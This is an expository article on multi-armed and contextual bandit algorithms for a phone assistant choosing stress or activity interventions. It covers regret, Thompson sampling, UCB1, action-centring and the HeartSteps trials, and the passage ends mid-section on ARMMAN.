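# Multi-armed bandits for an AI assistant that chooses which intervention to offer a user

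## The bandit problem and the moment of offering help

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of a repeated choice among options whose value the chooser does not know in advance. For example, a phone assistant might choose five times a day whether to offer a stressed user a breathing exercise, a short walk or nothing. It can learn which option helps this user most only by trying them, and each time it tries a worse option, the user gets less help than they could have. Websites that pick headlines and shops that set prices have the same problem, and the bandit is about the simplest model of it.

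The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for a slot machine. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a gambler in front of several machines that look alike but pay out differently. Each machine is an arm. The assistant's arms are the exercise, the walk and offering nothing. Offering nothing is an arm because stress often eases without help, but "intervention" means only something the assistant may offer to help. After each choice the algorithm receives a reward, a number that it tries to make large, such as 1 if the user reports feeling calmer half an hour later and 0 if not.

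The basic model has K arms and T choices. Each arm has its own fixed probability distribution of rewards, unknown to the algorithm, and each reward is drawn independently from the chosen arm's distribution. With a yes-or-no reward, an arm's mean reward is the probability that the user feels calmer after it.

The algorithm sees only the result of the arm it chooses. Slivkins contrasts this with an investor who buys one stock each morning and can see the evening prices of all of them. An assistant that suggests a walk at ten o'clock never learns what the breathing exercise would have done then. It therefore has to use some choices to learn about the arms (exploration) and others to pick the arm that looks best so far (exploitation), and early results can mislead. If the true success rates are 60% for the walk and 50% for the exercise, then after five tries of each, the exercise has the better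 record in about 26% of cases, and the two tie in another 24%. An assistant that then settled on the leader, breaking ties with a coin toss, would choose the wrong arm about 38% of the time.

### Regret

Researchers score a bandit algorithm by its regret, the reward it lost by not choosing the best arm every time. Write m for the mean reward of the best arm, and μ(t) for the mean reward of whichever arm the algorithm picked at choice t. Then

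R(T) = T × m − E[μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(T)]

The E stands for an average over repeated runs. The average is needed because the algorithm's choices depend on earlier rewards, which are partly luck, so the choices can vary from run to run. The formula uses the arms' mean rewards instead of the rewards received, so a lucky streak on a bad arm does not lower the regret.

The table below gives made-up means for the three arms and an assumed split of the assistant's first ten choices among them, averaged over runs.

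| Arm | Mean reward | Times chosen | Loss per choice | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing exercise | 0.5 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Short walk | 0.6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.3 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Ten walks would have brought 10 × 0.6 = 6 good results on average. The actual choices bring 2 + 2.4 + 0.6 = 5, so R(10) = 1, which is also the sum of the last column. Regret always equals the sum, over all arms, of each arm's shortfall against the best arm times the expected number of times the algorithm chose it.

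An assistant that learned nothing and offered the breathing exercise ten times in a row would also have a regret of 1, so exploring has not helped this user over ten choices. It does help over a month, which holds 150 choices at five offers a day. An assistant that always offers the breathing exercise loses 15 good results in that time, and 0.1 more with every further offer. One that offers nothing ten times and the exercise twenty times before settling on the walk loses 3 + 2 = 5, and no more after that. Theorists therefore care mostly about how regret grows with T. With a good algorithm, regret grows more slowly than T, so the loss per choice shrinks towards zero.

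Regret is a limited measure of how well the assistant helps. Nobody can compute it for a real user because the formula needs the true means, which are unknown, so researchers calculate it in simulations or prove upper bounds on it. Regret also compares the assistant's choices only with the best arm on the list. If the exercise, the walk and offering nothing all worked equally badly, every sequence of choices would have a regret of zero.

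### Adding context

A walk that calms the user on a free evening may be useless ten minutes before a meeting. In a contextual bandit, the algorithm receives the context before each choice and can base the choice on it. The context is the information the system has about the user and the situation at that moment, such as the hour, the place and the last reported level of stress. The mean reward of an arm can differ from one context to another.

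Suppose the walk's average of 0.6 comes from 0.8 when the user is free and 0.4 when the user is at work, with half of the choices in each situation, and the exercise averages 0.5 in both. The walk is still the best single arm, but the best rule that uses the context offers the walk when the user is free and the exercise when the user is at work, and it averages 0.65. Regret in the contextual bandit is measured against that rule, so ten walks in a row, which had no regret in the plain model, now have an expected regret of 0.5. However, the algorithm must now estimate six means instead of three from the same number of offers.

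Slivkins describes the contextual bandit as the case in which observable contexts fully explain any change in the rewards. This is a strong assumption to make about a person. If the user's response also depends on a quarrel at breakfast that the phone has no record of, the quarrel's effect appears in the data as noise or, worse, as a false pattern.

### A/B tests and full reinforcement learning

Most companies that compare two versions of a message run an A/B test, which is a randomised trial. It gives each version a fixed share of users, usually an equal one, and someone picks a winner from the results when the test ends. If the assistant split 300 offers equally among its three arms, 100 would go to the exercise and 100 to nothing, producing 10 + 30 = 40 fewer good results than 300 walks. A bandit adjusts the shares as the data come in, and would usually lose fewer. The mathematician Herbert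 Robbins saw this difference in purpose early on. He wrote in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952) that in the bandit problem "there is no terminal decision to make", because the experimenter wants the largest total and has no hypothesis to accept or reject at the end. The A/B test's result is easier to trust, however, because it collects a well-sized sample of every option, including the bad ones.

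In full reinforcement learning, the general theory of algorithms that learn by trial and error, an action also changes the state in which the next choice takes place. A walk at ten may leave the user fresher at noon, or with less time for lunch, and the algorithm has to include these effects in the walk's value. It maximises the reward now, plus γ times the next reward, plus γ² times the one after, and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future matters. If a walk at ten raises the chance of a calm noon by 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the walk is worth 0.09 more than its immediate effect. A bandit in effect sets γ to zero, so it leaves out this 0.09.

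Bandits ignore how an offer affects later occasions, and the practical argument for this simplification is speed. Greenewald, Tewari and colleagues (2017), in *Action Centered Contextual Bandits*, call contextual bandits a "middle ground" between very simple methods and full reinforcement learning. Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits*, prefer bandits for health apps because an app has little data on a new user and must become useful before that user leaves. Deliu, Williams and Chakraborty (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Modern Biostatistics*, tie the choice of model to the kind of treatment. A weight-loss programme might add text messages in the third week for people who have lost too little. Such a programme has only a few stages, set far apart, and the early ones shape the later ones. Researchers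 mostly use full reinforcement learning for these. A phone can offer help on hundreds or thousands of occasions per person, minutes or hours apart, and the usual theory is that each offer works in the moment or not at all.

The speed argument is sound, but it is no reason to believe that the morning's offer has no effect on the afternoon. The theory of momentary effects is a working assumption that suits the bandit method. Deliu and colleagues also warn that applied papers on phone-based support tend to use the term "reinforcement learning" when the method is a bandit.

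### From medical trials to phones

The model began in medicine. Thompson (1933), in *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, showed how to judge from small samples which of two treatments is probably better, so that early results could guide later research. Thompson disliked the cruelty of a trial that keeps assigning patients without regard to the results when one drug already looks better. The remedy, now called Thompson sampling, is to give each treatment with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best on present evidence.

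The slot machine arrived in the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush studied how mice learn which end of a T-shaped maze holds food, then had a two-lever machine built to give people the same problem. Robbins stated the general problem in 1952, using two coins of unknown bias and a dollar for every head. He compared simple rules by how much they lose in the long run against always tossing the better coin. Picking a coin at random and sticking to it can lose up to 50 cents a toss, while staying with a coin after heads and switching after tails loses at most 17.2 cents. The second rule's advantage can be small, though. Applied to a walk that works 60% of the time and an exercise that works 50%, it averages about 0.556, compared with 0.55 for choosing at random. Robbins then proved that a rule exists whose loss per toss approaches zero in the long run for any two coins. The rule tosses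 each coin at certain preset moments, which become rarer but never stop, and at all other times tosses the coin with the better average so far.

Michael Woodroofe added context to the problem in 1979, again with clinical trials in mind, but the phrase "contextual bandit" dates only from 2008, by which time the demand came from the internet. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) lists advertising, website optimisation and the routing of data packets as the modern uses. Websites suit the model well because they have many visitors, clicks come within seconds and a dull headline does little harm. In the 2010s, smartphones brought the method back to health applications, where there are fewer users, responses are slower and mistakes are more personal.

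### Decision points and outcomes

Health researchers had meanwhile developed their own vocabulary for the same situation. A just-in-time adaptive intervention is support whose type and timing adapt to the user's changing state. Its designers fix a set of decision points, the moments when the system chooses an arm for the user. They also distinguish the proximal outcome, an effect measured soon after the intervention, from the distal outcome, the lasting result the intervention is meant to produce.

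*MARS*, a study of support for people who are quitting smoking, closely resembles the assistant in the example. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* (2025) describes the study's parts, and the table compares them with the assistant's.

| Notion | The assistant | The MARS study |
|---|---|---|
| Decision point | Five times a day | Every two hours while the participant is awake |
| Arms | Breathing exercise, short walk, nothing | Prompt for an easy self-control strategy, prompt for a more demanding one, no prompt |
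| Context | Hour, place, reported stress | Reported stress |
| Proximal outcome | Calmer after half an hour | Use of self-control strategies in the past hour |
| Distal outcome | Less depression after two months | Seven days in a row without smoking by week 12 |

A bandit for such a system normally takes the proximal outcome as its reward, because the distal one comes far too late to guide the next choice. Deliu and colleagues note that the distal outcome is therefore not formally part of what the algorithm optimises. Designers expect it to improve because they believe, from theory or earlier studies, that the proximal outcome leads to it. An assistant could therefore get better at calming the user for half an hour at a time without reducing the user's depression.

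A just-in-time adaptive intervention can follow a fixed rule and learn nothing, as in "If reported stress is above 7 and the user is not driving, offer the breathing exercise." *Advancing mHealth with artificial intelligence*, from the d3c research centre at the University of Michigan, uses the term "personalised" only for systems that revise their rules from each participant's data, which a bandit can do. Fixed or learned, a rule can use only what the phone can sense or ask. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions to Reduce Sedentary Behavior and Promote Physical Activity* (2026) covers 12 distinct systems for physical activity in chronic disease. Most relied on wearables or phone sensors, and only a minority also used context such as location, weather or the time of day.

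Researchers use the micro-randomised trial to find out which offers work at which moments. It randomises each participant again at every decision point, whereas an ordinary trial randomises each person once and compares the groups at the end. The assistant's user would be randomised 150 times in a month, and the analyst could compare that person's half-hours after the offer of a walk with those after no offer, in the morning and in the evening, at work and at home.

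DIAMANTE, a six-month study of messages that encourage walking, shows how close a micro-randomised trial is to a bandit. Every day the system randomly chose a time window, a motivational message and a feedback message, with "no message" as an option for both kinds. The proximal outcome was the change in steps from the day before. For one group, the options were equally likely throughout. For another, they were equally likely for two weeks, after which a learning algorithm began to adjust the probabilities. A third group received no messages. A bandit that picks its arms at random and records the probabilities is in effect running a micro-randomised trial in which those probabilities change over time.

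### What the model assumes about a user

The mathematics of bandits holds for coins and slot machines, but it holds for a person only if several assumptions about that person and the assistant are true.

- The options stay fixed. The same arms are there at every decision point, and each keeps the same mean reward, at least within a given context. A user who is driving cannot take a walk, so even the three-arm example breaks this condition on most days. Švihrová and colleagues add that stable rewards are not what one should expect in a programme whose purpose is to change behaviour.
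- Every choice has a result that the system can measure as a number, preferably before the next choice. This includes the choice of nothing. If the reward is the user's own report of feeling calmer, the assistant has to ask for that report even after it has decided to leave the user alone, and the question is an interruption too.
- The user has no memory of earlier offers. The tenth breathing exercise works as well as the first, which rules out carry-over effects such as boredom and annoyance.
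- The assistant has permission to experiment. Some of the time it will choose an arm that it estimates to be worse, and with "nothing" on the list that means leaving a stressed person without an offer in order to learn what happens. The model has no place for a user who would refuse this, or for an arm that is too harmful to try even once.

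## How the algorithm decides when to experiment

An assistant that is allowed to experiment still has to decide how often to do it and with which arm. Suppose the assistant has made 14 offers to a new user, who accepted the breathing exercise 6 times out of 10 and the short walk 2 times out of 4. To keep the arithmetic simple, the reward is 1 for an accepted offer and 0 for a refused one, and the example leaves out the option to send nothing because a user can't accept it.

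A greedy algorithm always picks the arm with the best record so far. Here it would keep offering breathing as long as breathing's average stayed above the walk's 50%. Even if this user would accept 80% of walks, the algorithm would probably never correct its 50% estimate, because it would have stopped offering walks. The usual remedies are epsilon-greedy, upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling, which differ greatly in how they treat an arm with little data, such as the walk.

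### Epsilon-greedy and upper confidence bounds

Epsilon-greedy is appealing because it is easy to implement. The algorithm picks the arm with the best record with probability 1 − ε, and picks at random from all the arms, including the best one, with probability ε. If ε is 0.1 and there are two arms, the assistant offers the walk 5% of the time while it has the worse record, whether users have accepted it in 20 of 40 offers or in none of 100. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) also describes a decaying version, in which ε shrinks as the choices accumulate. This version has a lower guaranteed regret.

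Upper confidence bounds replace chance with optimism. The algorithm scores each arm by its average plus a bonus for being little known, then picks the highest score. In the standard version, UCB1, the score at choice number t of an arm with n tries behind it is

score = average reward + √(2 × ln t / n)

At the 15th choice, the walk scores 0.50 + 1.16 = 1.66 and breathing scores 0.60 + 0.74 = 1.34, so the assistant is certain to offer the walk. If the user refuses, the walk's score drops to 1.45, which is still ahead, so the assistant offers it again. Breathing leads only after a second refusal, by 1.35 to 1.31. An untried arm effectively has an infinite bonus, so the assistant offers it first.

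An acceptance rate can't exceed 1, so a score of 1.66 shows how large the bonus is when data are scarce. UCB1 is also deterministic, so the same record always leads to the same choice.

### Thompson sampling by hand

Thompson sampling starts with a belief about each arm, called a prior. The neutral choice is the uniform prior, under which every acceptance rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After s acceptances and f refusals, Bayes' rule updates the prior to a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution. Breathing, with 6 acceptances and 4 refusals, becomes Beta(7, 5), which has a mean of 7/12, or 58%. The walk becomes Beta(3, 3), which has a mean of 50% and a wider spread. At each decision point, the algorithm draws one random number from each distribution and offers the arm with the higher draw. The probability that it offers the walk therefore equals the probability, given this evidence, that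 the walk is the better arm.

When the parameters are whole numbers, that probability can be calculated by counting. Beta(7, 5) is the distribution of the seventh smallest of 11 random numbers between 0 and 1, and Beta(3, 3) is that of the third smallest of 5. Suppose we draw 11 such numbers for breathing and 5 for the walk, then sort all 16 together. The walk's numbers can occupy any 5 of the 16 places, which gives 4,368 equally likely patterns. The walk's draw is higher if at most two of its numbers come before breathing's seventh. There are 126 patterns with none before it, 490 with one and 980 with two, so the probability is 1,596/4,368 = 19/52, or about 37%.

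Suppose the draw favours the walk and the user accepts. The walk moves to Beta(4, 3), and by the same count its chance of being offered next rises to 107/221, or 48%. If the user refuses, the walk moves to Beta(3, 4) and its chance falls to 25%. If the assistant had offered breathing instead, the walk's chance would have moved only to 31% if the user accepted or 44% if they refused, because breathing already has ten results.

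With ten times as much data and the same averages, Thompson sampling has largely made up its mind, while the other rules have not moved:

| Rule | Chance of offering the walk next: walk 2 of 4, breathing 6 of 10 | The same: walk 20 of 40, breathing 60 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| UCB1 | 100% | 100% |
| Thompson sampling | 37% | 14% |

An untried arm keeps its uniform prior and gets 5/12 of the offers (about 42%) against this breathing record. The prior matters a great deal at this stage, and *A Review of Causal Decision Making* warns that an inaccurate one can cause too much or too little exploration. If the designers had started the walk at Beta(2, 8), as though they had already seen one acceptance and seven refusals, the same 2 out of 4 would give it under 6% of the offers instead of 37%.

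Thompson sampling is a rule of thumb. Thompson did not derive it as the solution to an optimisation problem, and *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) tries to work out what it optimises.

### The exploration that no algorithm can avoid

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that any algorithm that does reasonably well whatever the true rates are can never stop exploring. In the long run, it must choose each inferior arm at least c × ln T times in T choices, where c is larger when that arm's results are harder to distinguish from the best arm's.

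An arm that looks inferior might be the best one, and data from the other arms cannot rule this out, so the algorithm has to try that arm itself. A mistake loses more reward over a longer horizon T, so the chance of error has to shrink as T grows. Each extra try cuts that chance by a roughly constant factor, so the number of tries needed grows with the logarithm of T.

In the earlier example, the mean is 0.6 for the walk, 0.5 for the exercise and 0.3 for offering nothing. The constant c is about 49 for the exercise and 5.4 for offering nothing. Over 10,000 choices, the theorem requires about 450 tries of the exercise and 50 of offering nothing, which lose about 45 and 15 good results compared with always offering the walk. The exercise loses more because its mean is close to the walk's, so it takes many more tries to rule out.

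For one month of offers (T = 150), the same formula gives 245 tries of the exercise, which is more than the total number of offers. The theorem describes the long run, and a month with one user is far too short to count as that.

### A model of the benefit

A running tally per arm cannot use the context. Designers of health apps therefore tend to model the benefit of sending a message over sending nothing, as a weighted sum of features of the moment:

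benefit = β₀ + β₁ × (first feature) + β₂ × (second feature) + …

The algorithm keeps a normal distribution over the weights and updates it by Bayes' rule as rewards come in. In any context, this gives a normal distribution for the benefit of sending the message. Thompson sampling sends the message with a probability equal to the chance that the benefit is above zero. If the benefit has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, that probability is 69%. If later data halve the standard deviation without changing the mean, it rises to 84%.

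The benefit of a message is hard to estimate because the phone records only the reward, such as the steps in the next half hour, and most of those steps have nothing to do with the message. *RoME* (2023) attributes this difficulty to the baseline, which is the reward when the app does nothing. The baseline depends on the user's own decisions and shifts in complicated ways, while the benefit of a message tends to be much steadier.

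If the algorithm models the baseline incorrectly, it can estimate a benefit that doesn't exist. Suppose a user takes 200 steps after a morning decision point and 600 after an evening one, whether or not they get a message, and the algorithm has been sending messages on 20% of mornings and 80% of evenings. The user then averages 520 steps after a message and 280 without one. A model that leaves out the time of day attributes the 240-step difference to the messages, so the algorithm sends more of them.

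Action-centring, which Greenewald and colleagues brought into contextual bandits, removes this error. Write A = 1 if the message goes out and A = 0 if not, and let π be the probability with which the algorithm sent it. Multiply each reward by A − π. With a baseline b and a benefit d:

- With probability π the message goes out, the multiplier is 1 − π and the reward is b + d.
- With probability 1 − π it does not, the multiplier is −π and the reward is b.

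The average is π(1 − π)(b + d) − (1 − π)πb = π(1 − π)d. The baseline b cancels whatever its value, and dividing by π(1 − π) leaves the benefit d. In the example, this correctly gives zero for both mornings and evenings. The method works because the algorithm makes the random choice itself, with a known probability π.

The estimate is noisy. With b = 400 steps, d = 50 and π = 0.25, a single decision point gives either 1,800 or −533, and the estimates average 50 only over many decision points. To reduce this noise, Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, first subtract a rough model's prediction of the baseline from the observed step count. If the prediction is 380, the two possible estimates become 280 and −27. They still average 50 over many decision points, even though the prediction is wrong.

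Action-centring does not correct for changes in the benefit itself. Liao and colleagues found strong evidence of such a change in their first trial, where suggestions had less effect on activity the longer people stayed in the study. When the benefit changes over time, or its formula uses the wrong features, the centred estimate still converges to a linear approximation of the benefit, while an uncentred estimate may not converge to anything useful.

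### HeartSteps

The best-documented use of this algorithm is HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages walking. The first version ran as a 42-day micro-randomised trial with 37 sedentary adults. Five times a day, at moments such as the morning commute or after dinner, the app sent a suggestion with a constant probability of 0.30, and it did not learn during the trial. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* describes two kinds of suggestion, to walk for about ten minutes or to break up a spell of sitting.

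Greenewald and colleagues used the records to estimate how a bandit would have performed. They included both kinds of suggestion, which together had been sent with probability 0.6, and had each algorithm choose whether to send one. They estimated small gains in steps over the fixed probability, of 1.6% with ordinary Thompson sampling and 3.9% with the action-centred version. In simulations with a shifting baseline, the regret of the ordinary version grew in proportion to the number of choices, while that of the centred version grew more slowly.

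The second version put the bandit in charge. Liao and colleagues designed it for a 90-day trial in people with mildly raised blood pressure, again with five decision points a day. The reward is the logarithm of the step count in the 30 minutes after a decision point, and the working model is

reward = g·α₀ + π × (f·α₁) + (A − π) × (f·β) + noise

The benefit, f·β, depends on the recent dose of messages, the user's engagement with the app, the location, and how much the user's steps at that time of day had varied over the past week. The list g adds features that predict only the baseline, such as the steps in the previous half hour. In the first trial, those steps strongly predicted the next half hour's steps but not whether a suggestion would help. The middle term mainly reduces noise.

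The algorithm runs separately for each user, starting from a prior based on the first trial. For each feature with a clear effect in that trial, the team set the prior mean to the estimated effect and the prior spread to the variation among the 37 people. For features without a clear effect, they set the mean to zero and halved the spread, so that only strong evidence from the new user could make those features matter.

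The trial then followed this daily routine:

1. Each night the algorithm updates its belief about the weights from that user's data.
2. At a decision point the phone checks whether a suggestion is possible. If the user seems to be driving, it sends nothing.
3. Otherwise the algorithm computes the probability that the benefit exceeds a threshold, which allows for the recent dose of messages.
4. It moves that probability inside fixed limits, then sends the suggestion with the resulting probability.

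*Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, in which 91 people wore a tracker for a week, then received suggestions with a fixed probability of 0.25 for another week while the algorithm learned. The algorithm began choosing only after those two weeks.

The early evidence for the design is mixed. In simulations built from the first trial's data, it collected more reward than ordinary Thompson sampling for 29 of 37 simulated participants. It differs from ordinary Thompson sampling in both action-centring and the allowance for dose, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them helped. Seven of the first eight real users walked more after decision points than in their first week, when they received no suggestions, and the average increase across all eight was 125 steps. There was no comparison group, and the novelty of an app with several features could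 have caused the increase by itself.

For the eighth user, the estimated benefit fell below zero, yet the algorithm kept sending suggestions with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. A probability of 0.3 means that the estimate was only half a standard deviation below the threshold, so it was still uncertain after 75 days in the study, or about 375 decision points. Liao and colleagues concluded that the algorithm was probably sending too many suggestions, and proposed sending fewer when there is little evidence that they work.

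Later trials also used Thompson sampling. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lists three, with 59 cardiac patients for six months, 60 for nine months and 79 overweight adults for a year. It calls these versions 2 to 4, whereas in Liao and colleagues' paper version 2 is the blood-pressure trial.

### Why the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1

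Without limits on its probabilities, Thompson sampling ends up sending an intervention almost always or almost never in a given context as its estimates become more certain. Liao and colleagues kept the probability of sending between 0.1 and 0.8. Ghosh and colleagues give the limits as 0.2 and 0.8.

Action-centring needs such limits on π. If π is 1, A − π is always zero and the decision point contributes nothing to the estimate of the benefit. The average contribution is proportional to π(1 − π), which is 0.25 when π is 0.5, 0.16 at the limits of 0.2 and 0.8, and about 0.01 when π is 0.01. The limits also let the algorithm detect changes in a user's response and let researchers analyse the data afterwards.

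Greenewald and colleagues add a reason that concerns the user. People drift away from the app if they get too few messages and stop noticing the messages if they get too many, and a message that is almost certain to arrive at the same time every day doesn't suit people whose routines change. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes the same problem in HeartSteps as a limit on exploration, because each message sent to learn something also uses up some of the user's patience.

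Because of the limits, the algorithm keeps making some poor choices however much it learns. With a minimum probability of 0.1, a user for whom suggestions are useless still gets about 45 of them in 90 days if always available. With a maximum of 0.8, a user who always benefits misses one in five. Regret measured against the best possible choice every time would therefore grow indefinitely. Greenewald and colleagues instead measure it against the best policy that obeys the same limits. This is a sensible way to compare algorithms, but it doesn't count the losses the limits cause.

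### When exploration pays in a month

One offer a day for a month makes 30 decision points per user, and five a day for four weeks make 140. Consider the simplest plan for so short a horizon, which is to try each of two arms a set number of times and then stick with the leader. With true rates of 60% and 50%, the expected regret is:

| Tries of each arm before committing | 30 choices | 140 choices |
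|---|---|---|
| None (toss a coin and stick with the result) | 1.5 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| 20 | not possible | 4.6 |

Exploration saves about a quarter of one good result over 30 choices and more than two over 140. The gap between the arms' success rates matters as much as the number of choices. With success rates of 60% and 30%, trying each arm five times cuts the loss over 30 choices from 4.5 good results to about 2.5.

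Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, build this trade-off into a greedy algorithm that adds α imaginary successes and β imaginary tries to each arm's record. With α and β both 3, the walk's 2 out of 4 becomes 5 out of 7 and breathing's 6 out of 10 becomes 9 out of 13, so the walk leads 71% to 69%. The imaginary successes favor arms with few tries, and real data soon outweigh them. Larger values of α and β make the algorithm less likely to drop a good arm too early, but waste more offers on bad ones.

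For two arms, their formula for the best α reduces to a threshold. Adding imaginary successes lowers their bound on regret only if the number of choices exceeds

p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the better arm's success rate and d is the gap between the arms. For 60% against 50% the threshold is 24 choices, and for 60% against 55% it is 96. Turned round, with p at 60%, 30 choices justify extra exploration only if the gap is above about 9 percentage points, and 140 choices only if it is above about 4. The formula rests on an approximation that is most accurate for large α, so it is a rough guide at this scale. Since p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no reward, a noisier reward such as a half-hour step count should push the threshold up.

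Their simulations ran for 1,200 to 8,000 choices, far more than an assistant would make for one user. The table gives the average regret for two arms whose rates they drew at random between 1% and 99%.

| Method | 1,200 choices | 3,200 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 42.5 | 112 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 23.4 | 56.1 |
| UCB1 | 21.4 | 32.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| Greedy with imaginary successes, horizon unknown | 4.2 | 5.5 |

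Plain greedy does badly because in some runs it permanently abandons the better arm. But the arms in these simulations differ by about 33 percentage points on average, and few health messages differ that much. In an app where the interventions differ little and each user gets 30 offers, exploring gains little, and starting from a prior based on earlier users, as HeartSteps did, probably helps more than a more sophisticated rule.

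Some designers have explored heavily anyway. Liao and colleagues describe a weight-loss study that chose among three types of intervention twice a week for 12 weeks. The first 10 choices were random, and the other 14 were whichever type appeared best. Ten random choices give each type only about three tries, so unless the types differed greatly, chance mostly determined which one appeared best.

Xu and colleagues propose testing algorithms on simulated users to settle such questions before a trial begins. They trained a generative model on data from about 1,500 people who wore activity trackers but received no intervention, then refined it on data from the earlier HeartSteps trials. The model reproduced the step patterns of the next trial better than simpler simulators did. They have not yet used it to choose how much an algorithm should explore.

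### Learning from contexts that vary by themselves

An algorithm may need to explore very little if the user's situation varies in ways that change which intervention looks best. Suppose the current estimates favour the walk on free evenings and breathing at work. If the user alternates between the two situations, a greedy assistant, which always offers the intervention with the highest estimate, still gets fresh data on both.

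*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) proved that, with two arms and rewards that depend linearly on the context, the greedy algorithm's regret grows as slowly as that of the best algorithms, provided that the contexts are diverse. This condition is strict, because the contexts in which an arm looks best must vary enough for the algorithm to learn all of that arm's weights, whatever the current estimates are. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) showed in a related setting that, where the condition holds, the greedy algorithm almost matches the best regret rate that any algorithm could achieve on the same problem.

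Bastani and colleagues also give an ethical argument for exploring less, since in medicine it may be wrong to give a patient anything other than the treatment that looks best. Their Greedy-First algorithm starts greedy and uses the data to test whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should. It switches to a standard exploring algorithm only if they are not. They cite a later comparison on 524 public datasets, in which greedy beat a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400.

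The diversity condition fails, however, when an arm has its own constant term, an advantage or disadvantage that applies in every context. If the estimate of that term is low enough, the arm looks worse in every context and a greedy algorithm never chooses it again. The benefit formula in HeartSteps has such a term. A greedy version could therefore stop sending a user suggestions after one bad week, and would have no way to learn that the user had only been ill.

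## What counts as an arm, from a fixed list of messages to text written by a language model

In the earlier examples the arms were a breathing exercise, a walk and nothing, but designers of real systems divide interventions into arms in different ways. HeartSteps had two kinds of suggestion, yet the algorithm that Greenewald and colleagues ran on its records had only two arms, sending a suggestion and not sending one. They could instead have used three arms, one for each kind of suggestion and one for not sending, or a separate arm for every wording.

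An arm is one of the options the bandit algorithm chooses among, and everything the app sends under that option shares one reward estimate. Two messages belong to the same arm if, after a user responds well to one, the algorithm must raise its estimate for the other by the same amount, however different the messages look to the user.

A message is an arm if the algorithm keeps a separate record for it. A behaviour-change technique, which is a standard way of influencing what people do, such as describing the benefits of exercise, is an arm if all the messages that use it share one record. A technique at a given hour is an arm only if the system picks the hour. In DIAMANTE the system picked the time window as well as the messages, so a morning message and an evening message were different options. HeartSteps acted at five fixed times a day, so the hour was part of the context.

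When several messages share one arm, their combined record hides the differences between them. Suppose the assistant has two breathing messages and picks between them at random, and the user accepts the short one 70% of the time and the long one 50%. The breathing arm averages 60% and loses to a walk that the user accepts 65% of the time, even though the user accepts the short breathing message more often than the walk. Regret doesn't include this loss, because the short message is not an arm of its own. If the designers drop the long message halfway through, the arm's true average rises to 70%, and the average from its old record is too low.

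### What a longer list costs

Finer arms avoid that problem, but each arm needs its own tries. The table assumes one offer a day for 60 days, split equally among the arms. The last two columns also assume that the user accepts one arm 60% of the time and each of the others 50%. They show the chance that the best arm has the best record after 60 days, with ties broken at random, and the chance of picking it by a blind guess.

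| Arms | Tries of each | Typical error in an acceptance rate | Best arm leads | Blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 9 points | 78% | 50% |
| 4 | 15 | 13 points | 48% | 25% |
| 12 | 5 | 22 points | 16% | 8% |
| 21 | about 3 | 29 points | 8% | 5% |

With 21 arms, choosing from two months of data is hardly better than guessing. Five offers a day would give each arm 14 tries, about what four arms get from one offer a day. A bandit does somewhat better than an equal split because it moves offers away from weak arms, but it still has to try each arm before dropping it. For this reason, Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, limited their trial of exercise messages to four techniques. The standard catalogue has 93, more than a user could see even once at one message a day for 60 days.

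Designers can reduce the number of tries needed by assuming that arms resemble each other. For example, four techniques in three time windows make 12 arms. If the differences between techniques are the same in every window, the algorithm needs to estimate only six numbers: a starting level, three differences between techniques and two between windows. With five tries per arm, it can then use 15 tries of each technique to compare them, instead of 5. However, it would miss a technique that works only in the evening.

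### Sending nothing

A list of messages usually needs the option to send no message. Without it, the algorithm can only rank the messages against one another. If they all annoy the user, it settles on the least annoying one and keeps sending it.

How the designers add the "nothing" option affects how precisely they can estimate the effect of sending a message. Take an app with 12 messages, and let the reward be 1 if the user is active in the next hour. If "nothing" is a thirteenth arm with an equal share, 60 days include only four or five days without a message. The estimated difference between sending something and sending nothing then has a typical error of about 24 percentage points. If the app instead tosses a coin each day and picks a message only after heads, it gets about 30 days without a message and the error falls to 13 points. However, each message then gets two or three tries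 instead of four or five. *Generator-Mediated Bandits* (Brooks, Durham and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a learning algorithm, rather than a coin toss, decides whether to send a message. A second algorithm decides what kind to send and learns only from the occasions when a message goes out.

Sending no message can't be an arm if the reward is the user's rating, because nobody can rate a message they did not get. In the trial by Hofer and colleagues, the system learned from ratings and sent every participant a message every day, so the trial could not show whether any of the messages was better than no message.

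### When the arms are people

In some health programmes each arm is a person. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, and health workers can phone only a limited number each week. The algorithm chooses whom they should phone.

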